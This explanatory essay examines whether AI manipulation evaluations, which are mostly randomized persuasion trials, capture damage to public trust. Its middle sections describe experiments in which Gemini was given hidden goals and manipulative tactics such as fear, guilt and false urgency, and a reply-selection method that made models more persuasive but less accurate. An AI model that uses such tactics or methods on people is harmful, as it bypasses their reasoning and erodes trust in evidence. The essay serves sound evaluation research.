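# Measuring the loss of public trust, and not only individual belief change, in tests of AI manipulation

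## What manipulation tests measure, and what is meant by a loss of trust

A manipulation evaluation tests whether an AI system tries to change people's beliefs or actions by bypassing their reasoning, and whether it succeeds. AI developers and academic researchers usually have volunteers talk with a chatbot and record how much each volunteer's opinion or behaviour changes. Critics argue that this method leaves out a harm to the whole population. People who know that AI can produce convincing falsehoods may begin to distrust news, recordings and other evidence, including sound evidence, even if they never spoke to the chatbot in the test.

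A manipulation test can find no change in individual beliefs while the public loses trust, as an invented trial and a real event illustrate. Suppose that in March 2026 a research team asks 500 people to discuss a tax proposal with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and another 500 to chat with it about travel. Average opinion on the tax ends up the same in both groups, and the team reports no effect. In the real event, which took place that same month during the war with Iran, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave a video press briefing. Some viewers thought they saw six fingers on one of his hands, and concluded that the footage was AI-generated and that he was dead. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, followed the rumour day by day for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Netanyahu posted a second video from a café, showing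 five fingers on each hand, and some people doubted that one too. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM reported that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that the genuine briefing was AI-generated.

The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, according to monitoring data that Tuquero cites. That figure does not measure how many people believed the claim or how far anyone's trust in video fell, and media linked to the Iranian state helped spread the rumours. But some people did doubt authentic footage, and the invented trial includes no question that would have detected that doubt.

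### Persuasion, manipulation and the per-subject effect

Persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts, reasons and evidence, is open about its goal, and works only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The definition of manipulation excludes coercion, because coercion removes a person's options and leaves their reasoning alone.

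*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's public summary of the work, describes manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. It gives a medical example in which one model supplies facts that help a patient make a well-informed decision, while another uses fear to push the patient into a bad one. In the paper itself, Akbulut and colleagues take the stricter view that an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning already wrongs that person, even if it fails or the resulting choice turns out well. They therefore measure both propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, which researchers can count from transcripts. Efficacy is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change, and measuring it requires human participants.

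A participant may change their opinion because the chatbot frightened them or because it made a good argument, and researchers cannot tell which from the change alone. The DeepMind team therefore call their outcome "persuasive efficacy". Many of the trials relevant to AI manipulation are, strictly speaking, trials of persuasion.

Manipulation tests commonly use randomized comparisons. In the experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), participants rated a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI-written message or talked with a model, and answered the same items again immediately afterwards. Each person's treatment was random. This matters because people's answers drift for many reasons, including simply being asked twice. Randomly assigned groups should drift alike on average, so any further difference between them is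 due to the AI.

The per-subject effect is that difference: the average change among participants who met the AI, minus the average change in a comparison group. Take eight people who rate a proposal from 0 to 100. Four of them talk with the chatbot and move towards its position by 12, 8, 4 and 0 points, an average of 6. The other four do something else and move by 4, 2, 2 and 0 points, an average of 2. The per-subject effect is 6 − 2 = 4 points. (With eight people this could easily be luck, so real trials recruit hundreds or thousands.)

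An average effect of zero may hide large changes that cancel out, as when two people move up by 12 points and two move down by 12. What the effect measures also depends on what the comparison group did. In the experiment behind *DeliberationBench* (2026), comparison participants chatted with the bot about travel, so the effect includes everything that a conversation on the topic adds. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their comparison participants cards with one-sided arguments to read, so their effect includes only what the AI adds beyond the cards, and both groups could have moved a good deal even if the result were zero. The subtraction also removes any change that is the same in both groups. If a scandal over a fake video had made all eight people trust recordings 10 points less by the second rating, a per-subject effect on that trust would be 10 − 10 = 0.

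Researchers measure behaviour in the same way. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared the share of people who signed a petition after talking with an AI with the share who signed in a control group. If 30 of 100 people sign after talking with the AI and 20 of 100 sign in the control group, the effect is 10 percentage points. Some papers report the same result as an odds ratio, here (30/70) ÷ (20/80), or about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

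### Kinds of trust

"Loss of trust" can mean several things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines trust as the belief that another person or an institution will live up to one's expectations of good behaviour, a definition that *Trust and social capital* (Algan, 2018) defends. This definition covers trust in people and institutions, but the debate about AI also has to cover trust in single pieces of evidence and in AI systems.

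Social trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Newton and Zmerli, in *Three forms of trust and their association*, distinguish it from particular trust, which extends only to specific people or groups, such as family or an in-group. Surveys usually measure social trust by asking whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful". According to Kenworthy's *Trust* (2025), about a third of Americans now choose the trusting answer. The share fell steeply between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, decades before generative AI, and has slipped slowly since.

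Institutional trust is trust in bodies such as the press, the courts, science or government. It can change quickly, and in the opposite direction to social trust. Brehm and Savel report in *What Do Survey Measures of Trust Actually Measure* that 29% of respondents in one poll trusted the US government most of the time or nearly always just before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that some 64% of Americans did just afterwards. Trust in other people was meanwhile in the long decline that Kenworthy describes. Whether a survey found a rise or a decline in trust would therefore have depended on which kind of trust it asked about and over what period.

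Trust in a particular piece of evidence, such as a recording, document or photograph, is the belief that it shows what it appears to show. It depends partly on what a person thinks of recordings in general and partly on what else they know. In the Netanyahu case, the café published its own pictures of the visit, and PolitiFact matched the beams and shelves in the video to older images of the interior. A viewer who had become wary of online video in general could still have accepted this video because of that evidence.

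Trust in AI systems is also distinct from trust in institutions. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants took advice from a manipulative AI agent. Some saw warnings about its tactics in the interface during the interaction, while the rest learned of the manipulation only at the end. Both groups trusted AI in general less after the final explanation than at the start. Because both groups had used the agent, there was no unexposed group for comparison, and the explanation itself may have caused much of the drop. Such a drop is also not necessarily a loss for society. Someone who trusts chatbots less may rely more on a newspaper that checks its facts, which would raise institutional trust.

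### Generalized distrust and the liar's dividend

A reader who stops believing a website that has fooled them has learned something useful. Generalized distrust is lowered trust that spreads beyond the deceiving source to sources, people or evidence uninvolved in the deception. The boundary is not always clear, because one manipulative chatbot is some evidence about other chatbots, particularly those built in the same way, so some spread may be sensible. Damage is clearer when a person rejects authentic material that they would otherwise have rightly accepted.

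The liar's dividend is the benefit a person with something to hide gains by falsely calling true evidence fake, when fakes are known to be common. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named it in their 2019 article *Deep Fakes*. A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video, made or altered by AI, that shows something that did not happen. Most of the harms in their survey come from people believing a deepfake, but the liar's dividend comes from people disbelieving true evidence.

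Suppose a genuine video shows a politician taking a bribe. While the public assumes that video is hard to forge, "it's a fake" is a weak defence. Chesney and Citron argue that this defence becomes more plausible as people learn that convincing forgeries exist, even if the politician never makes or commissions a deepfake. The liar's dividend therefore grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, because a warning meant to protect people from false videos also supplies an excuse for dismissing true ones. They add that people who already want to disbelieve an accusation will find the excuse convenient.

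Attempts to collect the liar's dividend by dismissing real evidence as fake are easy to find. In September 2025 a video circulated of someone throwing bags out of a White House window. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that President Trump called it "probably AI-generated" after his own staff had confirmed it was real, and said at the same press conference, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI." Such attempts can fail, as they did for an Iowa man who tried to keep a video of a sexual assault out of his trial. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes how he argued, among other things, that AI can now fabricate such footage. The victim had recognized her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on his hand. The defence offered no evidence that anyone had altered the video, and the state's supreme court upheld his conviction. We can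 learn little from this case about how the same claim would fare in politics, because courts have rules for authenticating evidence and time to apply them, which voters scrolling through a feed lack.

### The dispute

Official definitions of the risk refer to large numbers of people but describe the damage as changed beliefs and behaviour. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for companies that build general-purpose AI models, defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory warning threshold at a model that can substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". That threshold does not cover a person who never uses the model but has stopped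 believing what they see on the news. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of harm in its list of possible harms, which ranges from the exploitation of individuals to an erosion of public trust in information systems. The disagreement is over whether tests on individuals are an adequate guide to that loss of public trust.

One view is that tests of individual belief change are the right basis for assessing harm to society. A model distorts a population's beliefs by distorting the beliefs of the people in it, and a randomized comparison can attribute those changes to the model before release, with more confidence than surveys of a whole society usually allow. Akbulut and colleagues base their experiments partly on the reasoning that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, though they concede that one-to-one conversations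 only partially address manipulation at that level.

A second answer is that such tests miss the main harm. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that courts, elections, journalism and finance all rely on the assumption that evidence is authentic, and that cheap synthetic media weakens this assumption. On this view, the damage reaches people who never used the model and were never persuaded of anything false. It would also reach a trial's comparison group, so the difference between the groups would not show it.

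The remaining answer is that the feared harm is overstated. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) summarize research finding that false news has modest effects, because it makes up a small part of most people's information and readers discount sources they know to be biased. Their own experiments partly support this view. Politicians who falsely claimed a scandal was fake regained some support, mainly when people read about the scandal in text, but the claims did not lower general trust in the media.

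## The case for measuring change in each person

The best argument for individual tests is that they suit a developer's decision about whether to release a new model. When trust in the news falls across a country, the cause may be a war, an election, a scandal, one of a dozen AI models, or something else. A randomized trial isolates the effect of talking to the model, and it is also quick. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI*, evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most kinds of test. That may be long enough to recruit a few thousand people online, but it is far too short to measure a change in a nation's trust.

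Measuring change in each person can also link an effect to a particular model, which a national survey cannot do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they took to be equal in size. The August 2024 version moved people's opinions by 8.6 points out of 100, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. The versions differed in their post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. A developer who finds such an increase before release can retrain the model, restrict it or withhold it. Once both versions and their competitors are in use, tracing a change in public opinion to any one of them becomes very hard.

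In such a trial, the model may change partway through, and people in the comparison group can easily open a chatbot of their own. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes these problems, among others, based on interviews with 16 researchers with experience of trials of how AI affects human performance. Evaluators can reduce both problems by using a single model version throughout and keeping the session short. In their policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues forbade participants to leave the browser window, to stop them from discovering that the non-profit organisations in the study were invented.

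### How Google and the EU define the danger

Whether it is enough to measure change in each person depends partly on what the test is meant to detect. Under the April 2026 version of Google's safety framework, a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation only if it can change beliefs and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts", where severe harm could reasonably follow beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. Google treats this as a risk of misuse, in which someone deliberately uses the model against others. It assesses a new model before the first release outside the company, and considers the risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the framework's thresholds. The results of an experiment on a few thousand volunteers can therefore affect whether Google releases the model to the public.

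A trial can measure the change in beliefs and behaviour that this threshold requires, but whether severe harm would follow is a matter of judgement. Google advises against costly security measures for such a model because it expects the harm to develop slowly and thinks society could defend itself. It fully reassesses later versions of a model only if it finds a material gain in capability, which it judges partly from general benchmarks. The two versions of GPT-4o suggest that this process could miss an increase in persuasiveness, because post-training could make a model more persuasive without a matching gain on those benchmarks.

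The EU code defines harmful manipulation more broadly. It lists "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting" as means of manipulation, and identifies conversations of several turns and influence that people cannot reasonably detect as particular concerns. Unlike Akbulut and colleagues, the code does not explicitly exclude honest, rational persuasion, although its drafters may have intended the word "distortion" to do so.

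Companies that follow the code must also show that their tests have internal and external validity. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test, and randomization and large samples are good ways to achieve it. External validity means the result is a fair guide to what the model does elsewhere, which is much harder to show for an online study with small stakes. The code's signatories have discussed how to define realistic scenarios for manipulation tests, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a meeting summary from the digital-policy project CADE. The examples discussed included chatbots and widely circulated AI-generated content, and a conversation with one volunteer does not reproduce that wide circulation.

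### The Google DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). They recruited 10,101 people through online crowd-work platforms and tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025.

Each participant began by giving a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies this was their support for a policy of national interest. In finance they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they stated a preference between two invented food supplements. The researchers then assigned participants at random, about a third to each condition:

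- In the explicit condition, Gemini had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- In the goal-only condition, Gemini had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions forbade it to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- In the comparison condition, participants never met Gemini and turned over information cards that favoured one side.

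Conversations with Gemini lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards everyone gave their view again.

For their main results, the researchers counted people instead of averaging points. Someone who began on the opposite side of 50 from the goal counted as a "flip" if they crossed over. Someone who began at 50 or on the goal's side counted as "strengthened" if they moved further towards the goal. These counts are easy to read, but they discard how far each person moved. If Gemini argued in favour of a policy, a move from 49 to 51 counted as a success, but a move from 5 to 45 did not.

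The researchers also tested whether people would act on their new views. In the policy studies, they invited participants to sign a petition and to give up part of a bonus ($3 in the US) for a campaigning organisation. Finance participants could ask to see a professional adviser and could stake a bonus on the portfolio they had chosen. Health participants could ask for a consultation and could trade their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this at the end and made their choices believing their own money was at stake. The stakes were low because it would be unethical for researchers to cause real harm in order to measure it.

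In the policy studies, Gemini changed more views than the cards did and persuaded more people to agree to sign the petition, in both the explicit and goal-only conditions. It did not significantly increase donations. In finance, it beat the cards on both measures of belief and on the money staked. In health, Gemini reversed more views than the cards did when explicitly told to manipulate, but in the goal-only condition it was worse than the cards at strengthening views. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safeguards on medical subjects may have made its conversation less engaging, and that the health cards, which posed as reviews from focus groups, may have been unusually persuasive. If the cards were unusually persuasive, Gemini would look weaker in health only because it was compared with a stronger baseline.

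Results also varied by country. In 22 of 24 direct comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US. A company cannot safely assume that results from one population hold for another.

For the policy studies, the researchers also used another language model to count how often Gemini's messages contained any of eight manipulative tactics. They first checked this model's judgements against human ratings. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses in the explicit condition and 8.8% in the goal-only condition. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their views on the policy questions or agreed to sign. In finance, explicit instructions helped only to strengthen views people already held.

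This finding is a good argument for measuring people directly, because a developer who had only counted tactics in transcripts would have rated the explicit version more than three times as dangerous. It also makes it hard to tell how much of the effect was manipulation. Participants were less likely to change their view when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or made participants doubt their environment. But the researchers did not randomize individual tactics, so Gemini may have used fear or guilt mostly with people who were already resisting.

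### How large the effects are

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far a conversation with an AI model moves people compared with no persuasion at all, which a comparison with one-sided cards does not show. Their three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4.5, one of the most advanced models of May 2025, moved average opinion by 10.5 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A 200-word message by the same model moved it by 6.9 points. One month after the first experiment, the researchers asked people again about the issues they had discussed with GPT-4o, and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

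Because the models all faced similar tests, the researchers could also work out what makes one more persuasive than another. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with 1.6 extra points. Instructing a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear AI will do, added only 0.4 points.

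The team then tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change a participant's mind most, and sent that reply. This added 2.3 points to the open-source models' original effect of 7.3 points, and an average of 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models. Newer models may well have larger effects, but the same experiment could measure those too.

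The researchers used language models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims that the persuading models had made in the conversations. The methods that made these models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Finding this required checking the conversations as well as the participants' answers, because a 10-point change counts the same in the average whether an invented statistic or a true one caused it.

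In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues report experiments on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, AI agents persuaded voters effectively by presenting relevant facts and evidence. This makes it less likely that the British findings are peculiar to Britain, although Hause Lin and David Rand belonged to both teams.

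### From one person to a population

Those who favour individual tests can argue that the results can be multiplied to estimate harm to society, even though a ten-point shift in one volunteer is not itself such a harm. If *e* is the average effect of one exposure and *n* is the number of people exposed, the total effect is *e* × *n*. If people see many different messages, the total is the sum of *e* × *n* for each message.

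Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, used this approach to estimate how much Facebook content had discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated against COVID-19. They first ran experiments on a total of 18,725 people to measure how 130 vaccine headlines affected the intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility. The researchers then used machine learning to predict the effects of 13,206 links that were popular on Facebook between January and March 2021, and combined those predictions with data on how often people had seen each link.

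Few Facebook users saw links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation, although these links did more damage per view than unflagged stories that implied vaccines were harmful. According to CIDRAP, a news service on infectious disease at the University of Minnesota, flagged links received 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of 2.7 billion. The unflagged stories, many of them from mainstream newspapers, received hundreds of millions. More than 50 million users saw a single *Chicago Tribune* article about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. The estimated drop in vaccination intentions per Facebook user was 0.05 percentage points from all the flagged links and 2.28 points, about 46 times as much, from the unflagged stories.

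Across about 233 million American users, 2.28 points corresponds to about 5.3 million people's intentions. Intentions don't always lead to vaccination, and Allen's own estimate, published by MIT Sloan, is that about 3 million more people could have got vaccinated had they not seen these stories. Even the lower figure is a large public harm, and the researchers reached it by measuring small changes in individuals. Flagged links would have seemed the main danger from the experiments alone, while view counts alone would have shown which stories were popular but not whether they put anyone off vaccination.

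The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. Hackenburg and colleagues' results for leading models fit this pattern. In their last experiment, the most persuasive of four commercial models had less than 1.4 times the effect of the least persuasive, while the number of users can vary far more than that between models.

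This makes the answer hard to get before release, because a developer can measure *e* in advance but can only forecast *n*. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists the number of users among the possible sources of risk. CADE reported that the European Commission's AI Office met with the code's signatories on 17 July 2026 and discussed how information on real-world use could complement pre-release tests.

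Differences in reach can reverse a ranking of chatbots by their effect per person. Suppose that a conversation with chatbot A raises the share of people who refuse a vaccine by 5 percentage points, and that 200,000 people have such a conversation. We would expect 0.05 × 200,000 = 10,000 extra refusals. Chatbot B raises the share by only 0.5 percentage points, but it comes with a popular phone and 20 million people have the conversation, so we would expect 0.005 × 20,000,000 = 100,000 extra refusals. A safety test that measured only the effect per person would rate A as ten times worse than B, even though B causes ten times as many extra refusals.

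The example needs a difference in percentage points. An odds ratio like those Akbulut and colleagues report is not enough by itself, because the same ratio implies far fewer extra people taking an action when it is rare than when it is common.

The calculation also assumes that effects last until people act. If 40% of the effect survived for a month, roughly as with the political opinions in Hackenburg's experiment, and people decided a month after the conversation, chatbot B would cause 40,000 refusals instead of 100,000. Repeated conversations might raise the number, but we can't assume that the tenth has the same effect as the first. The same problem applies to the Facebook data, in which 233 million users viewed vaccine-related links 2.7 billion times, an average of more than 11 views each.

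Another assumption is that people do not affect one another. If chatbot B puts someone off vaccines, that person may convince a friend, or the friend may talk them out of it. Such interference can make the true total higher or lower than *e* × *n*. The estimate also assumes that the volunteers respond much as the wider public would. But trial participants discuss a topic because researchers pay them to, and people who choose to discuss vaccines with a chatbot in ordinary life may have firmer opinions, or more doubts, than average.

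For public trust, the most important assumption is that the researchers measured the right outcome. Allen and colleagues estimated effects on the intention to get vaccinated. If the same stories made some readers distrust health agencies or others distrust newspapers, the 2.28 points do not include that loss. Multiplying the effect by a larger audience does not correct the omission, because the unmeasured harm is still counted as zero.

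A defender of individual tests can reply that this is a fault in the questionnaire, not the method. Researchers could ask about trust before and after the conversation, and multiply any change by the number of people exposed. That is a good reply for distrust among people who use the model, but the calculation does not count people who lose trust after only hearing what such models can do.

Akbulut and colleagues make a modest claim for their experiments. They tested text, without audio or video, and did not examine the use of AI to produce deceptive content for other campaigns. They also acknowledge that their evaluation "only partially addresses" concerns about the manipulation of groups or whole societies, because it covers one person and one model at a time.

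## The case that these tests miss harm to shared trust

The results from Akbulut's and Hackenburg's teams can be accurate and still miss a loss of public trust. This can happen if the researchers measure the wrong outcome, if the people harmed never used the model, if the comparison group loses trust too, or if opposite changes cancel out in the average. A better questionnaire would solve some of these problems, but others come from the design of the trial.

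### How a trial can miss a loss of trust

In the invented trial described earlier, 500 people discussed a tax with a chatbot and 500 others chatted about travel, and average support for the tax ended up the same in both groups. If the chatbot also made up quotations from newspapers and some participants noticed, trust in newspapers might have fallen from 60 to 52 points out of 100 in the tax group and stayed at 60 in the travel group. The chatbot would have caused an 8-point loss of trust, but the team would have reported no effect because it asked only about the tax.

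Real experiments have the same gap. The manipulation section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "systemic erosion of trust" in a heading but gives the loss of public trust only half a sentence. The experiments that Bengio and colleagues review there generally measure how far people agree with a statement before and after contact with AI. Their table of seven representative experiments lists effects on outcomes such as policy opinions, belief in conspiracy theories and answers to trivia questions. None of the seven is a change in trust, and the list of evidence gaps that follows does not mention public trust.

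Even with added questions about trust, these tests would miss the loss of trust among people whom the researchers never recruit. Suppose that 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents use a chatbot, and each loses 10 points of trust in local news. The other 99,000 only hear that the chatbot has been producing fake local stories, and each loses 1 point. Multiplying the per-subject effect by the number of users gives a loss of 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 points. The other residents lose 99,000 points between them, so the calculation misses about nine-tenths of the harm.

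The comparison group may also lose trust during the trial. If a scandal about faked videos lowers average trust in recordings from 60 to 55 in both groups, the per-subject effect is (−5) − (−5) = 0. Researchers who look at each group separately will see the decline, but they cannot determine its cause from the trial, because random assignment only lets them explain differences between the groups.

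In that example the cause lies outside the trial, but participants can also affect one another. Someone who used the chatbot may tell a friend in the comparison group how convincing its fabrications were, and the friend may grow suspicious too. Statisticians call it interference when one person's exposure changes outcomes for others. An ordinary trial assumes that each person's answers depend only on that person's own treatment. If that assumption is false, the comparison group no longer shows how people would have answered without the AI. If the chatbot lowered trust by 7 points among its users and, through their conversations, by 5 points in the comparison group, the trial would measure a loss of only 2 points.

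Before a model's release, few people outside the trial can have used it or heard about it, so the comparison group probably gives a good estimate of what would happen without that particular model. But a trial at that stage can't measure effects on the wider public, because they haven't happened yet. Interference matters more in trials of models and fakes already in circulation, and researchers can look for it by assigning whole groups of people to different treatments.

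Averages can hide a loss of trust even when researchers ask the right people the right question. Suppose 100 people each rate their trust in recordings at 60, and a person needs a rating of at least 55 to accept a recording as evidence. After talking with a chatbot, 50 of them rise to 70 and 50 fall to 50. The average is still 60, and if the comparison group also stays at 60, the per-subject effect is zero. But only 50 people would now accept a genuine recording as evidence, down from 100. Researchers can detect this by reporting how many people moved in each direction, as well as the average.

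### People who resist the chatbot

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that trials comparing people's opinions shortly before and after a conversation treat persuasion as something a message does to one person at a time, and that the average can hide very different reactions. They write about chatbots that correct false beliefs and explicitly exclude the use of AI to create disinformation. Their criticism still matters for manipulation tests, which mostly use the same kind of trial.

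Much of their evidence comes from Costello and colleagues' 2024 experiment with DebunkBot, a chatbot that tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The experiment succeeded by the usual measure. According to Bengio and colleagues, the chatbot reduced belief by 16.5 percentage points among 2,190 participants. But Wardle and colleagues read the conversations and found that some participants had resisted angrily. One wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Others argued that liberals program all AI chatbots.

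Wardle and colleagues ask how such an experience might affect a person's later dealings with AI. They cite research on advertising, in which people who felt deceived by one campaign came to think of all advertising as deceptive. A similar reaction to chatbots would be generalized distrust. The transcripts cannot show whether this happened, because they end with the conversation and some participants may have distrusted chatbots all along. Costello's team followed up with participants and found that the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted two months, so the complaint about short-term measurement applies less to this experiment than to most. But a follow-up question about a conspiracy theory does not measure trust in chatbots or anything else.

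Wardle and colleagues want to keep randomized trials because they show cause and effect, but would add repeated measurements, close reading of transcripts and follow-up interviews, especially with people who resisted. These additions would help with outcomes that researchers failed to measure and with reactions that cancel out, but would not reach people who never took part.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

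The philosopher Regina Rini explains how AI could lower trust even among people who have never used it. Most of what anyone knows about public events comes from other people's word. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that video and audio recordings make it more reasonable to rely on that word because they help keep people honest.

Recordings do this partly by exposing particular lies. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. He resigned within weeks. Rini thinks recordings matter more for their effect on people who describe public events. Knowing that someone may have recorded the event gives even a dishonest person a reason to tell the truth. She calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" ("epistemic" means related to knowledge).

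Recordings work as a backstop only if people expect them to settle disputes. Rini imagines a "backstop crisis", in which a recording seems to show a politician's misconduct and the politician calls it a deepfake. Experts argue for weeks about lip movements and blinks, and the public divides along party lines. Even if most people judge that recording correctly, they learn that any recording is open to dispute. After several such crises, liars would have less to fear from recordings, so people would have less reason to trust ordinary testimony from strangers, including honest ones whom nobody has recorded or faked.

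A dispute over footage can be dangerous even when the footage is probably genuine. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, then president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some opponents said the video was a deepfake, and some believed he was dead. Rini thinks the video was probably authentic, since Bongo later reappeared, but reports that the accusation contributed to an attempted coup.

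A test that asks people only about their own beliefs might not detect that recordings have become less effective at discouraging lies. The philosopher Hyska argues that deepfakes disrupt common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A corrupt official who still trusts recordings may lie more freely because he expects the public to dismiss any recording that comes out. Researchers could detect this change in expectations by asking people what they think others would believe.

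An obvious objection to Rini is that people still believe much of what they are told, despite a long history of doctored photographs. Stalin's retouchers cut his rivals out of pictures, and Photoshop has been widely available for decades. Rini gives several reasons why deepfakes may be worse, including that video is more gripping than a still image and that machine learning allows mass production. Her most interesting reason is that people have relied on video to check photographs. When a photo from 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist looked for video of the same moment to find out whether it was real. If people stop trusting video, they will have no better-trusted kind of recording to check it against.

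She also points out that a second recording used to be strong confirmation. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter, and said no camera had captured it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles. These were convincing because hardly anyone could have faked a matching video overnight, but good enough deepfake tools would make that possible.

Rini describes her claims about the consequences of backstop crises as "speculative and somewhat vague", and she limits the backstop mainly to public events. But her argument leads to a prediction that researchers can check. She wrote that "within a few years" people might have little reason to trust the testimony of strangers. If people respond by trusting strangers less, the decline should appear in surveys of social trust.

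### How fakes weaken true evidence

Another philosopher, Don Fallis, expresses the threat in terms of probability. Fallis (2021), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, explain his measure. A video carries information that an event happened if such a video is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it did not. The amount of information depends on this ratio:

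P(video | event) ÷ P(video | no event)

The top line is the probability of the video if the event took place, and the bottom line is its probability if the event did not. Convincing fakes raise the second probability, so the ratio falls. The measure also depends on the viewer, because a fake that someone recognizes at once does not make genuine videos less informative to that person. But people often do not recognize fakes. In one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

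Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 officials have taken a bribe, so any one of them has a 10% chance of being guilty before anyone sees a video. Half of the bribes are caught on video, which gives 50 genuine videos. If each of the 900 innocent officials has a 0.1% chance of being shown in a convincing fake, we would expect 0.9 fakes. An official who appears in a video taking a bribe is then guilty with a probability of 50 ÷ 50.9, or about 98%.

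Now suppose that fakes become easy to make and the probability rises to 0.1. There are still 50 genuine videos, but also 90 fakes, and a video implies guilt with a probability of only 50 ÷ 140, or 36%. This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. (For simplicity, nobody makes fakes of guilty officials.)

| Probability of a fake for each innocent official | Genuine videos | Expected fakes | Chance that an official in a video is guilty | Fallis's ratio |
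|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.9 | 98% | 500 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 9 | 85% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 90 | 36% | 5 |

In this example, each of the 50 genuine videos is much weaker evidence than it was, although the same officials are guilty and nobody has persuaded anyone of anything. A trial that measured whether the fakes had convinced people of a false accusation could find no effect, because sensible viewers would have become sceptical of every video.

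Genuine videos keep some of their value as evidence. A video still raises the chance of guilt from 10% to 36%, which might be enough to justify an investigation. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis said that if deepfakes became cheap and easy, videos would be "no more probative, than a drawing". The example above shows that fakes would have to be extremely common for video to lose all its value as evidence.

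More evidence can also make up for some of the loss. If each video has a ratio of 5, two independent videos of the same bribe raise the chance of guilt to 74%, and three raise it to 93%. But if one person could easily have faked all three, the extra videos add much less, which is why Rini worries about fakers who can produce a matching recording on demand.

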